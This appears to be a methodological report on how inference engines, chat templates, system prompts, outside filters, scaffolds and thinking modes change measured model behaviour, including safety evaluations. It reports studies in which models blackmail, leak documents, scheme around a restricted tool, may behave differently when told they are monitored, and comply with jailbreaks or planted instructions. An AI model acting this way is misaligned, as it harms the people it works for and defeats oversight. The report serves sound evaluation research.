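Differences between inference engines can be consistent, so repeating the runs doesn't remove them. Pape and colleagues compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) against Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four tests. Every run used greedy decoding, 16-bit weights, the same H100 GPU and one request at a time, and they applied the chat template themselves. They repeated each run with 12 random seeds.

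| Highest minus lowest score across the six programs, in points | GSM8K (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | SimpleQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.4 |

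The largest gap was for the small R1 model, which scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference library and 61.9% with Ollama. All 12 Ollama runs gave the same score, so a researcher who checked only the variation between repeats would have missed an error of more than 16 points.

Two hidden defaults explain most of that gap. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, even though Pape and colleagues had told it to use their text unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse words and numbers it has already written. A step-by-step calculation has to reuse numbers. Removing the marker raised the R1 model's score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. (The two gains add up to more than the gap, so their effects probably overlap.)

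LMDeploy added the marker for the R1 model too, and scored 73.5%. Without the marker it scored 78.2%, almost the same as the remaining engines. On this test, engines agreed closely once they received the same text and applied the same sampling settings, of which "temperature 0" was only one.

Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues corrected the defaults. Engines save time by reusing earlier computations and combining steps, which changes the rounding. Such changes moved R1's score on GPQA Diamond by up to 3.5 points, or seven questions, in no consistent direction. The overall spread barely changed at a temperature of 0.7 and was slightly larger on another type of GPU.

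The success rate of attacks on the R1 model also varied between engines, by 8.9 percentage points on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests for testing a model's safeguards. That is about nine requests if the test used the benchmark's standard 100. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently on every engine. Pape and colleagues traced the causes only on the mathematics and science tests, so it is unclear how much of the 8.9 points came from the two hidden defaults.

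The ranking of the five models matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test. The exception was on GPQA Diamond, where Qwen3 4B led the R1 model by 35.9% to 33.3% with the reference library but trailed it by 35.4% to 35.9% with LMDeploy. Pape and colleagues point out that the other models were usually too far apart to change places.

But this check ran all the models on the same engine each time, which cross-developer studies rarely do. With the reference library, Llama 3.1 8B beat the R1 model on GSM8K, 84.2% to 78.5%. If a study had run Llama with Ollama and the R1 model with the reference library, Llama would have lost, 74.3% to 78.5%. Proprietary models always run on their developers' own systems, so any comparison with open-weight models has to mix engines.

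Readers often cannot check for this problem. Pape and colleagues used a language model to find 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran open-weight models locally. Of the 2,257 that offered no code, only 36% named the engine.

### How many repeats does a rare behaviour need?

If a behaviour has a probability of p in each run, the chance of never seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing:

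p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

| Independent runs without the behaviour | Rate that remains possible (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that never deceives in 100 runs may still have a true deception rate of nearly 3%. Comparing models takes even more data. If one model misbehaves in 3 of 100 runs and another in none, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time between two equally safe models. With 100 runs each, if one model never misbehaves, the other has to misbehave in at least 6 runs for the difference to meet the usual 5% threshold.

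Repeats at a temperature of 0 are not independent. If "refuse" leads by 2 logits, 100 greedy replies to the same prompt will normally all be refusals, and the formula would put the compliance rate below 3%, even though the rate at a temperature of 1 is 12%. The greedy runs show only the model's most likely reply to that prompt, so repeating them adds almost nothing.

The limit also applies only to the settings used. At a temperature of 0.3, the same model would comply about once in 800 attempts, so 100 attempts would usually produce no compliance. A study that tests one model at 0.3 and another at 1 could find a rare behaviour in only one of them, even if their logits were identical.

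For estimating how often a model misbehaves in general, new prompts are usually more informative than repeating old ones. Suppose a study sends 10 prompts 10 times each and sees no misbehaviour. If the behaviour depends mostly on the prompt, the study has closer to 10 independent observations than 100, and the upper limit on the misbehaviour rate for similar prompts is nearer 26% than 3%.

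## What do system prompts, templates and outside filters add?

The text and software around a model can change its measured behaviour by 80 percentage points or more. In one 2026 experiment, a safety instruction in the system prompt cut GPT-4.1's blackmail rate from 91% to 9% but left DeepSeek Chat's almost unchanged. In DeepSeek's own tests, a filter outside the model cut R1's rate of unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts from 85.9% to 4.3%.

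### One list of messages, several texts

A study usually stores each test as a list of messages, which each model's chat template turns into different text. Kimi K2's template starts a turn with a marker for the role, the role's name and a second marker. For the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, each turn should start with a single marker, and a model page on Hugging Face includes a warning not to forget it when writing prompts by hand.

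Templates can also add text that the researcher did not write. If the researcher supplies no system message, the template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models inserts one that identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The gpt-oss template adds its own system message, which identifies the model as ChatGPT by default. It puts the researcher's system message into a separate developer message, which ranks below the template's system message and above the user's messages.

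Testing software can also add a system message. Epoch AI compared the system messages that four packages use when running GPQA-Diamond. Two send none, and one sends "You are a helpful assistant." The fourth, OpenAI's simple-evals, sends that sentence to models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long system prompt to Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no system message to reasoning models. Two models tested with the same package may therefore receive different instructions.

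For the first version of R1, DeepSeek advised against any system prompt, even in benchmarks, and told users to put all instructions in the user message. It reversed this advice for the May 2025 version, R1-0528. NVIDIA's copy of the newer model card lists support for system prompts as a change. DeepSeek's website and app add a system prompt that includes the date.

Many behavioural tests put the scenario in the system prompt. Developers often train models to prioritise system instructions over the user's, but to varying degrees. If a system prompt tells an agent to pursue a goal above all else, one model may treat this as an order from its operator and another as background. A higher rate of misbehaviour could then reflect greater obedience to system prompts. If the system prompt instead contained a safety instruction, the same obedience could lower the rate.

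Suppose model A misbehaves in 40% of runs when the scenario is in the system prompt and in 20% when the same text is in the user's message, while model B misbehaves in 25% either way. A looks 15 points worse than B in the first design and 5 points better in the second. Following each developer's advice on where to put the scenario would not settle which result is right, because the scenario would then have different authority for different models. Researchers can test every model both ways and report whether the ranking stays the same. If services offer different message roles, researchers may have to drop some tests, as happened with developer messages when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

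Even an instruction about answer format can change a model's score. For its mathematics tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a prompt from the Chinese developer Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Test scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

### How template faults broke Kimi K2's tool calls

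vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 on the vLLM inference engine. The post's author used K2-Vendor-Verifier, Moonshot AI's test of tool calling, which sends 4,000 requests. Through Moonshot's own API, the model made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid. On vLLM it made 248, and only 218 were valid.

The main fault was that prompts for Kimi K2 didn't end with the markers that open the assistant's turn. The model's template adds these markers only if the engine switches on an option. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a model's template code lists by name, and Kimi's code didn't list this one, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt then stopped after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering the user.

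Another fault affected conversations that already contained tool calls, which often come with an empty text field. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, and the template, which expected plain text, printed the list into the prompt as code.

vLLM also discarded some usable calls when it read the replies. Kimi K2 labels each call with the word "functions", the tool's name and a number. If earlier messages used another style of label, the model sometimes copied it, and vLLM's parser failed. Moonshot's API avoids this problem by rewriting old labels before the model receives them.

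After Moonshot corrected the template, the model made 1,325 calls on vLLM, of which 1,007 were valid according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. The post's success rates before and after the fix aren't directly comparable, because the earlier rate of under 20% is a share of the calls the model should have made, while the later rate of 76% is a share of the calls it did make. Valid calls on vLLM rose from 17% to 78% of the 1,286 valid calls made through Moonshot's API. The post's figure of 99.925% is the share of requests that completed, with or without a valid tool call.

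Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. In Moonshot's API, a component called the Enforcer prevents these calls by stopping the model from generating the name of any unavailable tool. The developer's API is therefore a good reference for how the product behaves, but it can hide how the model behaves without such controls. A study of whether agents try to call tools they have not been given could record such calls on vLLM but none through Moonshot's API, although the weights are the same.

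### How far instructions move each model

A 2026 study on the LessWrong forum tested 22 models from nine developers in simulated workplaces. Depending on the scenario, an agent could blackmail someone, leak confidential documents or let a person come to serious harm. The researchers compared the standard system prompt with four variations:

- **Safety:** do not put human safety at risk.
- **Monitored:** a compliance team will review your actions.
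- **Unmonitored:** no human will see your actions.
- **Permissive:** all strategies are acceptable.

They accessed the models through OpenRouter, ran each condition 100 times at temperature 1, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. The table shows results for the blackmail scenario.

| Developer | Model | Standard prompt | With safety instruction | Change in points |
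|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% | −82 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 0–1% | 0–1% | about 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 94% | 73% | −21 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash | 95% | 10% | −85 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 99% | 64% | −35 |

GPT-4.1 blackmailed 19 percentage points more often than DeepSeek Chat with the standard prompt, but 65 points less often with the safety instruction. Both differences are much too large to be due to chance, so the ranking of these two models depends on one instruction. DeepSeek's models also differ greatly from one another, so it is hard to generalize about how one developer's models respond to instructions.

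Kimi K2.6, from Moonshot, varied the most, with a range of 94 points across conditions. GPT-4.1's rate was 24 points lower when it was told that a compliance team would review its actions than when it was told that nobody would see them. The difference was 17 points for Mistral's Ministral 8B and 4 points for DeepSeek V3.2.

The permissive prompt had its clearest effect on small models. In *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, an earlier post from the same project, three permissive lines raised Ministral 8B's rate from 18% to 68% and that of Google's Gemma 3 12B from 28% to 61%. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 0% to 1%, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B stayed at 0%.

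A rate of zero in one scenario is weak evidence about the others. Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked documents in 49% of runs. The effect of an instruction also depends on the scenario. For V4 Pro, the safety instruction cut leaking from 54% to 12%, and the permissive one raised it to 100%. In the scenario where a person could come to serious harm, the safety instruction cut V4 Pro's rate from 91% to 10–13%, and the permissive one hardly changed it.

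High rates were not confined to Chinese or open-weight models. Google's proprietary Gemini 3.1 Pro blackmailed in 95% of runs and leaked in 97%.

The study has several weaknesses as a comparison of developers. Its roughly 7,000 responses, at 100 per condition, cover about a fifth of the 330 possible combinations of model, scenario and instruction, so the developers' models were not all given the same tests. The 100 runs in each condition repeat one scenario, so they give a precise rate for that scenario but weak evidence about similar ones. Unless the researchers prevented it, OpenRouter may also have sent different conditions to different providers, though provider differences are unlikely to explain shifts of 80 points.

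The monitoring result is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that some models hide bad behaviour when they expect a review, but they acknowledge that a model could also treat "a compliance team will review your actions" as a request to behave well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the blackmail scenario as a test in all 100 runs. One reader suggested that this might explain the very low rates of the newest models, and the researchers agreed that a more realistic system prompt would be worth trying.

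### Scaffolds

In agent tests, the system prompt is only one part of the scaffold, which also sets how long the agent may work and whether it keeps its earlier reasoning between turns. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A study that ran Kimi K2 Thinking on its best scaffold and another model on a weaker one could therefore give Kimi an advantage of up to 15 points from the scaffold alone. Epoch AI finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

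Epoch AI considers one standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding the most a model can do. A standard scaffold is easier to reproduce, but it may suit some models better than others, especially if a developer trained its model on particular tools.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran every agent test with the same scaffold, a simple loop of reasoning and tool use, and gave each model the same token budget. It notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the system prompt, the scaffold and the budget. The budget counts output tokens in full and new input tokens at 23%, so a model that reasons at length uses it up sooner.

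These results all measure capability, and equally careful measurements of deception or cheating are lacking. There is still reason to expect the scaffold and budget to affect these behaviors. An agent can tamper with a test file only if the scaffold lets it edit files, and a small budget may end the task before cheating would help.

### Safeguards outside the model

Many services also check the conversation with separate software, using an input classifier for the user's message and an output classifier for the reply. If either flags the text, the user may get an error, a stock refusal, an empty reply or a reply that breaks off partway. A downloaded open-weight model has no such filters unless the researcher adds them.

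*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's technical report, describes DeepSeek's own filter. Software first checks the user's message against a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message, R1's reply and 11 safety rules to another model, DeepSeek-V3. The service withdraws the reply if V3 finds a violation.

DeepSeek tested this system with 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, first as written and then combined with jailbreak instructions drawn from a set of 2,232. GPT-4o classified the replies as safe, unsafe or rejected.

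| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Rejected, plain questions | Unsafe, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% |

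The figures for the three American models include the effects of any outside filters their services had. On both kinds of question, R1 has the highest unsafe rate of the four models without its filter and the lowest with it.

If a model gives unsafe replies at a rate u and the filter stops a share c of them, the service's unsafe rate is

u × (1 − c).

For R1, c was about 66% on plain questions and 95% on jailbreaks. The jailbreak instructions may have contained more of the listed keywords, which would explain why the guarded service did better on jailbreaks than on plain questions.

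The filter also blocked harmless replies. On plain questions, the share of replies that GPT-4o rated safe fell from 69.2% to 64.2%, because rejections rose by more than unsafe replies fell. Counting every rejection as good behaviour would hide this effect.

On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1's safety score was 35.0% without the filter and 89.3% with it. The best of the three American models scored 84.0%. DeepSeek attributes much of the unfiltered model's low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. DeepSeek has an interest in these results and wrote the 1,120 questions itself, but it had little reason to exaggerate how unsafe its model is without a filter.

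*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers believe that OpenAI's check for policy violations, which catches some unsafe prompts, contributed substantially to the difference. They could not switch the check off, so their result does not show how much of the difference came from o3-mini itself.

These filters screen for harmful content, so they should affect tests of misuse far more than tests of deception or cheating. For example, a classifier for weapons or malware would not flag a false progress report to a user.

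### Testing a model and testing a guarded service

Whether to leave the filters on depends on what a study wants to know.

| Question | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| How does the trained model behave? | Outside filters off, if the developer agrees | Official weights without filters |
| What will an ordinary customer encounter? | Public service, filters on | A named service that customers use, with its filters |
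| What could a determined misuser obtain? | Public service, filters on | Downloaded weights, including copies altered to remove refusals |

The third question justifies this seemingly unequal comparison, because someone who wants help with an attack can download an open-weight model and avoid every filter, but has to get past the filters of a proprietary service. The result measures how easily the model can be misused, which is partly a consequence of releasing the weights, so it does not show that one developer trained its model to refuse less.

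In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI configured the American models differently for capability and safeguard tests. For capability tests, it ran Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with outside safeguards disabled, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. For safeguard tests, it used the American models' public configurations, including their filters. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without added filters, as someone hosting them privately would.

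GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. Some of that gap may come from the American models' classifiers. CAISI warns that the developers' own APIs might give different results, especially in security and safeguard tests. It also calls its results for open-weight models a lower bound on misuse, because it tested only prompts and users can remove refusals by altering the weights.

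Government institutes can sometimes get access to a proprietary model without its filters, but most researchers cannot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also used American models with their outside safeguards disabled, and OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of their safeguards for their 2025 exercise. Without such access, a study can still record which refusals came from a filter, if the service reports this, and give results with and without them. Leaving out the blocked requests does not show how the model itself behaves, though, because nobody knows how it would have answered them.

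### How CAISI tested DeepSeek in 2025

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

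NIST's summary does not explain how CAISI ran the models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the developers' APIs. That is plausible for DeepSeek and gpt-oss but not for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran the Chinese weights on its own servers and reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud APIs. It probably did the same in 2025.

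If so, CAISI compared DeepSeek's weights alone with proprietary services and one American open-weight model, gpt-oss. The comparison with gpt-oss would come closest to comparing models alone, but the 8% figure combines results for the American reference models. It is also unclear whether the proprietary services had outside safeguards switched on during the jailbreak tests.

A filter alone can produce a gap of this size. In DeepSeek's own tests, adding one cut R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%. Those tests used different jailbreaks and a different version of R1, so the figures cannot be used to correct CAISI's, but they make it likely that DeepSeek's official service would have complied far less often than 94% of the time. The 94% figure is relevant to a company that plans to host R1-0528 without a filter, or to a government worried about misuse of the weights, but it is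 a poor estimate of what users of DeepSeek's app would have encountered.

CAISI ran DeepSeek V3.1's weights directly when it tested for political bias, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results. According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones in one dataset, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The difference probably comes from the model's training.

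## Which thinking mode should be tested?

A study should usually test a hybrid model both with and without reasoning. In one published test, switching reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful answers from 30.9% to 41.5%, but in tests of deception, reasoning has made models more honest. Many studies give only a model's name, which can refer to either mode and to several sets of weights.

### How Qwen3 switches modes

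Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in spring 2025, can either write a reasoning trace before answering or answer directly. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first trained the largest models to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of replies with and without reasoning. The replies without reasoning had an empty block where the trace would go, so the models learned to answer directly when the block was empty.

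| What the user does | What the model receives | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the default) | The conversation | A reasoning trace, then the answer |
| Adds /no_think to a message | The conversation, including the command | An empty reasoning block, then the answer |
| Sets enable_thinking to False | The conversation and an empty reasoning block | The answer |
| Sets a thinking budget | Its own reasoning up to the limit, then a sentence telling it to stop | The answer |

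The enable_thinking setting belongs to the chat template, which writes the empty block into the model's turn before the model starts. The /think and /no_think commands are ordinary text in a user or system message, and the model is meant to follow the last one it finds but can fail to do so. Qwen3-32B scored 98.9 out of 100 in Alibaba's own test, which inserted the commands at random into long conversations.

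A thinking budget limits the number of tokens in a model's reasoning trace. When the trace reaches the limit, the software cuts it off and adds a sentence saying that time is short and the model must answer from the reasoning it has. Alibaba did not train Qwen3 to answer from incomplete reasoning, but found that the models could.

Switching thinking off removes the separate trace, but the model may still reason in its answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, gave Qwen3-8B problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. It solved 63% with thinking on, writing about 11,400 tokens per reply, and 24% with thinking off, writing about 4,100. Its replies with thinking off contained 184 uses in total of words such as "wait" and "hmm". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode, wrote about 1,700 tokens per reply and never used these words. A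 grader in a deception test could therefore count a lie as part of the model's answer even though the model had considered and rejected it.

Setting the thinking budget to zero is not always the same as turning thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video, compared the two settings. They produce the same prompt for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. For the newer Qwen3.8-27B, a zero budget adds a line to the prompt that sets the reasoning effort, and Google's Gemma 4 gets an extra marker. Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and a related model scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with a zero budget than with thinking off.

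### Why Alibaba split its models, then merged them again

In July 2025 Alibaba replaced its largest hybrid model with two separate models. The Instruct model never produces a reasoning block (Hugging Face, *Qwen3 235B A22B Instruct 2507 FP8*), while the Thinking model always reasons, and its template opens the reasoning block for it (Hugging Face, *Qwen3 235B A22B Thinking 2507 FP8*). Alibaba said it had consulted users and would train the two kinds separately to get the best quality from each (ActuIA, *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*).

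Lin, writing from inside the Qwen team in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, says that customers who process large batches of simple tasks want short, cheap and predictable replies, while a good reasoning model spends more tokens on hard problems and explores alternatives. Lin writes that training one model for both behaviors tends to make it mediocre at each unless developers choose the data carefully, and that the team did not get everything right.

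The technical report shows a small loss of this kind. After Alibaba added the non-thinking mode and did more general training, Qwen3-32B's score in thinking mode fell from 83.8% to 81.4% on AIME 2024 and from 68.4% to 65.7% on a programming test. Alibaba accepted this trade-off because the model improved at following instructions.

Among other Chinese developers, Z.ai and DeepSeek released hybrids, GLM-4.5 and V3.1, while Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking as a reasoning version of its earlier Kimi K2, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. Alibaba has since returned to hybrids with Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. A researcher therefore can't infer the mode from the developer and has to check each release.

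### What "Qwen3-235B" can refer to

"Qwen3-235B" can refer to at least four configurations: the original hybrid model with thinking on, the same model with thinking off, the July Instruct model and the July Thinking model. Turning thinking off lowered the original model's AIME 2025 score from 81.5% to 24.7%.

Hosts use the name Qwen3 235B for different models. LM Studio's *qwen3 235b a22b* is the original hybrid, with thinking on by default, and NVIDIA's *qwen3 235b a22b* also offers both thinking and non-thinking modes. Google Cloud's *Qwen3 235B* describes a model that can switch between the two modes, but the only version it lists is the July Instruct model, which cannot reason in a separate trace. A researcher who moved a test from LM Studio to Google Cloud and kept the default settings would change both the weights and the mode.

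Papers can create the same ambiguity. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), "Qwen3-32B" means the model with thinking off, a setting chosen to save money and time. A reader who saw only the main results could easily assume that the model ran in its default mode, with thinking on. An appendix explains the choice and shows that thinking would have raised the main score only from 0.985 to 0.992.

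### Switches and effort levels

Proprietary developers offer similar controls under different names. Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a hybrid that could reply normally or with "extended thinking", and API users could set a token budget for the thinking. OpenAI uses named effort levels. Google's Gemini 2.5 models take a token budget, and its Gemini 3 models take a named level.

| Model | Control | Can users turn reasoning off? |
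|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, original release | On/off switch, commands or token budget | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | Choice between two sets of weights | Only by choosing the Instruct model |
| Qwen3.8-27B | On/off switch and effort setting | Yes |
| gpt-oss | Three effort levels | No |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Effort levels | Yes, with "none" |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On/off switch and token budget | Yes |
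| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | Token budget or named level | No |

Effort levels have no common unit. "High" is meant to make a model reason more than "medium" would, but the number of tokens depends on the model and the question. A token budget sets a maximum, and the model may stop well before it. Two models may therefore do very different amounts of reasoning even if both are set to "high" or both have a budget of 10,000 tokens.

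Some pairs of models cannot be matched on thinking mode. In their hospital study, Nakao and Takemoto found that thinking can be turned off for Qwen3, but Gemini Pro has no equivalent setting.

### Does reasoning make models safer?

Reasoning can make a model more or less safe, depending on the behaviour and the model. The cleanest evidence comes from open-weight hybrid models, because researchers can turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) did this with four small Qwen3 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether their answers to harmful requests were unsafe. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested three larger ones on 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes many jailbreaks, and used Meta's Llama Guard as the judge.

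| Qwen3 model | Latif and colleagues, thinking off | Thinking on | *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | – | – |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | – | – |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | – | – |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14B | – | – | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 32B | – | – | 30.9% | 41.5% |

The share of unsafe answers rose in all seven comparisons. Latif and colleagues found significant differences for their three smaller models. With 2,000 prompts per mode, the 10.6-point rise for the 32B model is about seven standard errors and the 3.3-point rise for the 14B model is about two, if we treat the two sets of replies as independent. The two studies used different prompts and judges, so only the changes within each study are comparable.

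In an example from *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), a user asked Qwen3-4B for a leveraged trading strategy that would multiply profits tenfold and ignore the risks. The model refused with thinking off, but with thinking on it began by restating what the user wanted and then worked through how to provide it. One pair of replies is weak evidence, but a model that starts by planning an answer may be less likely to refuse.

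*SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made Qwen3-0.6B and the 235B model riskier but made the mid-sized models safer. The researchers think that mid-sized models use the reasoning to recognise harmful intent, while the largest one finds innocent explanations for harmful requests.

Different measures may explain part of this disagreement. *SafeRBench* scored each answer's risk from 0 to 3, while the other two studies counted unsafe answers. If thinking led to more unsafe answers but made each one milder, the average risk could fall while the count rose. *SafeRBench* also ran open-weight models at their recommended settings. Alibaba recommends different sampling settings for each mode, so *SafeRBench*'s comparison probably changed the sampling as well as the reasoning.

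Comparisons between separately trained models are harder to interpret. Latif and colleagues also tested OLMo 3, an open American family whose Instruct and Think models share a starting point. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the final Think model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of prompts and the Instruct model to 3.9%. The two models had different training data and goals, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap. The same problem would affect a comparison of Alibaba's July models.

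*Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made models more honest in realistic situations where they could deceive someone. But when reasoning made one model switch to an honest answer in a given scenario, this did not predict the same switch in another model. A study therefore cannot measure the effect on one model and use it to correct the results of the others.

### Reasoning in proprietary models

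*Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) also found mixed effects. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly with reasoning on, but with it off in some additional runs. Its scheming tests put agents in 13 simulated situations, 100 times each. In one, an agent had promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but could get a much better result by using it.

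Opus 4 did worse on these tests with reasoning on than with it off. But the models with the lowest scheming rates, Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, also had reasoning on, and OpenAI found no consistent pattern. OpenAI had developed almost all the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, so the scenarios may not be equally hard for every model.

OpenAI also reports that Claude did better without reasoning in one jailbreak scenario, where a mathematics tutor had to avoid giving students the answer. In the detailed results, Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. That comparison changes the model as well as the mode, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning than the scheming result for Opus 4.

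Effort levels can change strategy too. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), models played a game in which an impostor has to eliminate the other players without being caught. GPT-5-mini won 58% of its matches as the impostor at the original effort level and 21% at high effort. At high effort, it kept waiting for moments without witnesses while the other players finished their missions. The high-effort result comes from only 24 matches, and winning less often doesn't mean the model deceived less. Still, counting attacks would have made the model look more peaceful at high effort.

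The same change in thinking mode can also affect two models by different amounts. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much a source's polished presentation increased its influence on a model, using an index where higher numbers mean a larger effect.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
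| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The gap between Sonnet and Qwen is 0.37 with thinking off and 0.29 with it on. If a study ran Sonnet without thinking and Qwen with it, the gap would shrink to 0.24. The reverse pairing would widen it to 0.42. Qwen is less easily swayed in every case, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the thinking modes used.

### Three failures that produce no error message

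A study can request one thinking mode and test another, because **the setting may not reach the model**. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss-120b through OpenRouter at all three effort levels, but Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct level, so the model performed the same at each. Epoch AI noticed the problem because it had tested all three levels. A researcher who had requested only "high" would have seen a normal-looking score.

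Artificial Analysis also found that some other endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same requested level. Researchers can send the same few prompts at the lowest and highest levels and compare the token counts. If the counts hardly differ, the setting probably had no effect. Comparing the counts with those from a reference deployment would also reveal an endpoint that produces too few reasoning tokens at every level.

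**An output limit can stop the model before it answers.** A thinking budget, by contrast, leaves room for an answer. Alibaba allowed Qwen3 32,768 output tokens in most of its tests and 38,912 on AIME, while Google Cloud limits its Qwen3 235B to 16,384. That may be enough for the Instruct model, but a thinking model with the same limit would sometimes run out of tokens before answering.

Raising the limit does not always help. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 thinking models that never stopped reasoning on some prompts. The evaluators set the software to force an answer after 32,000 tokens.

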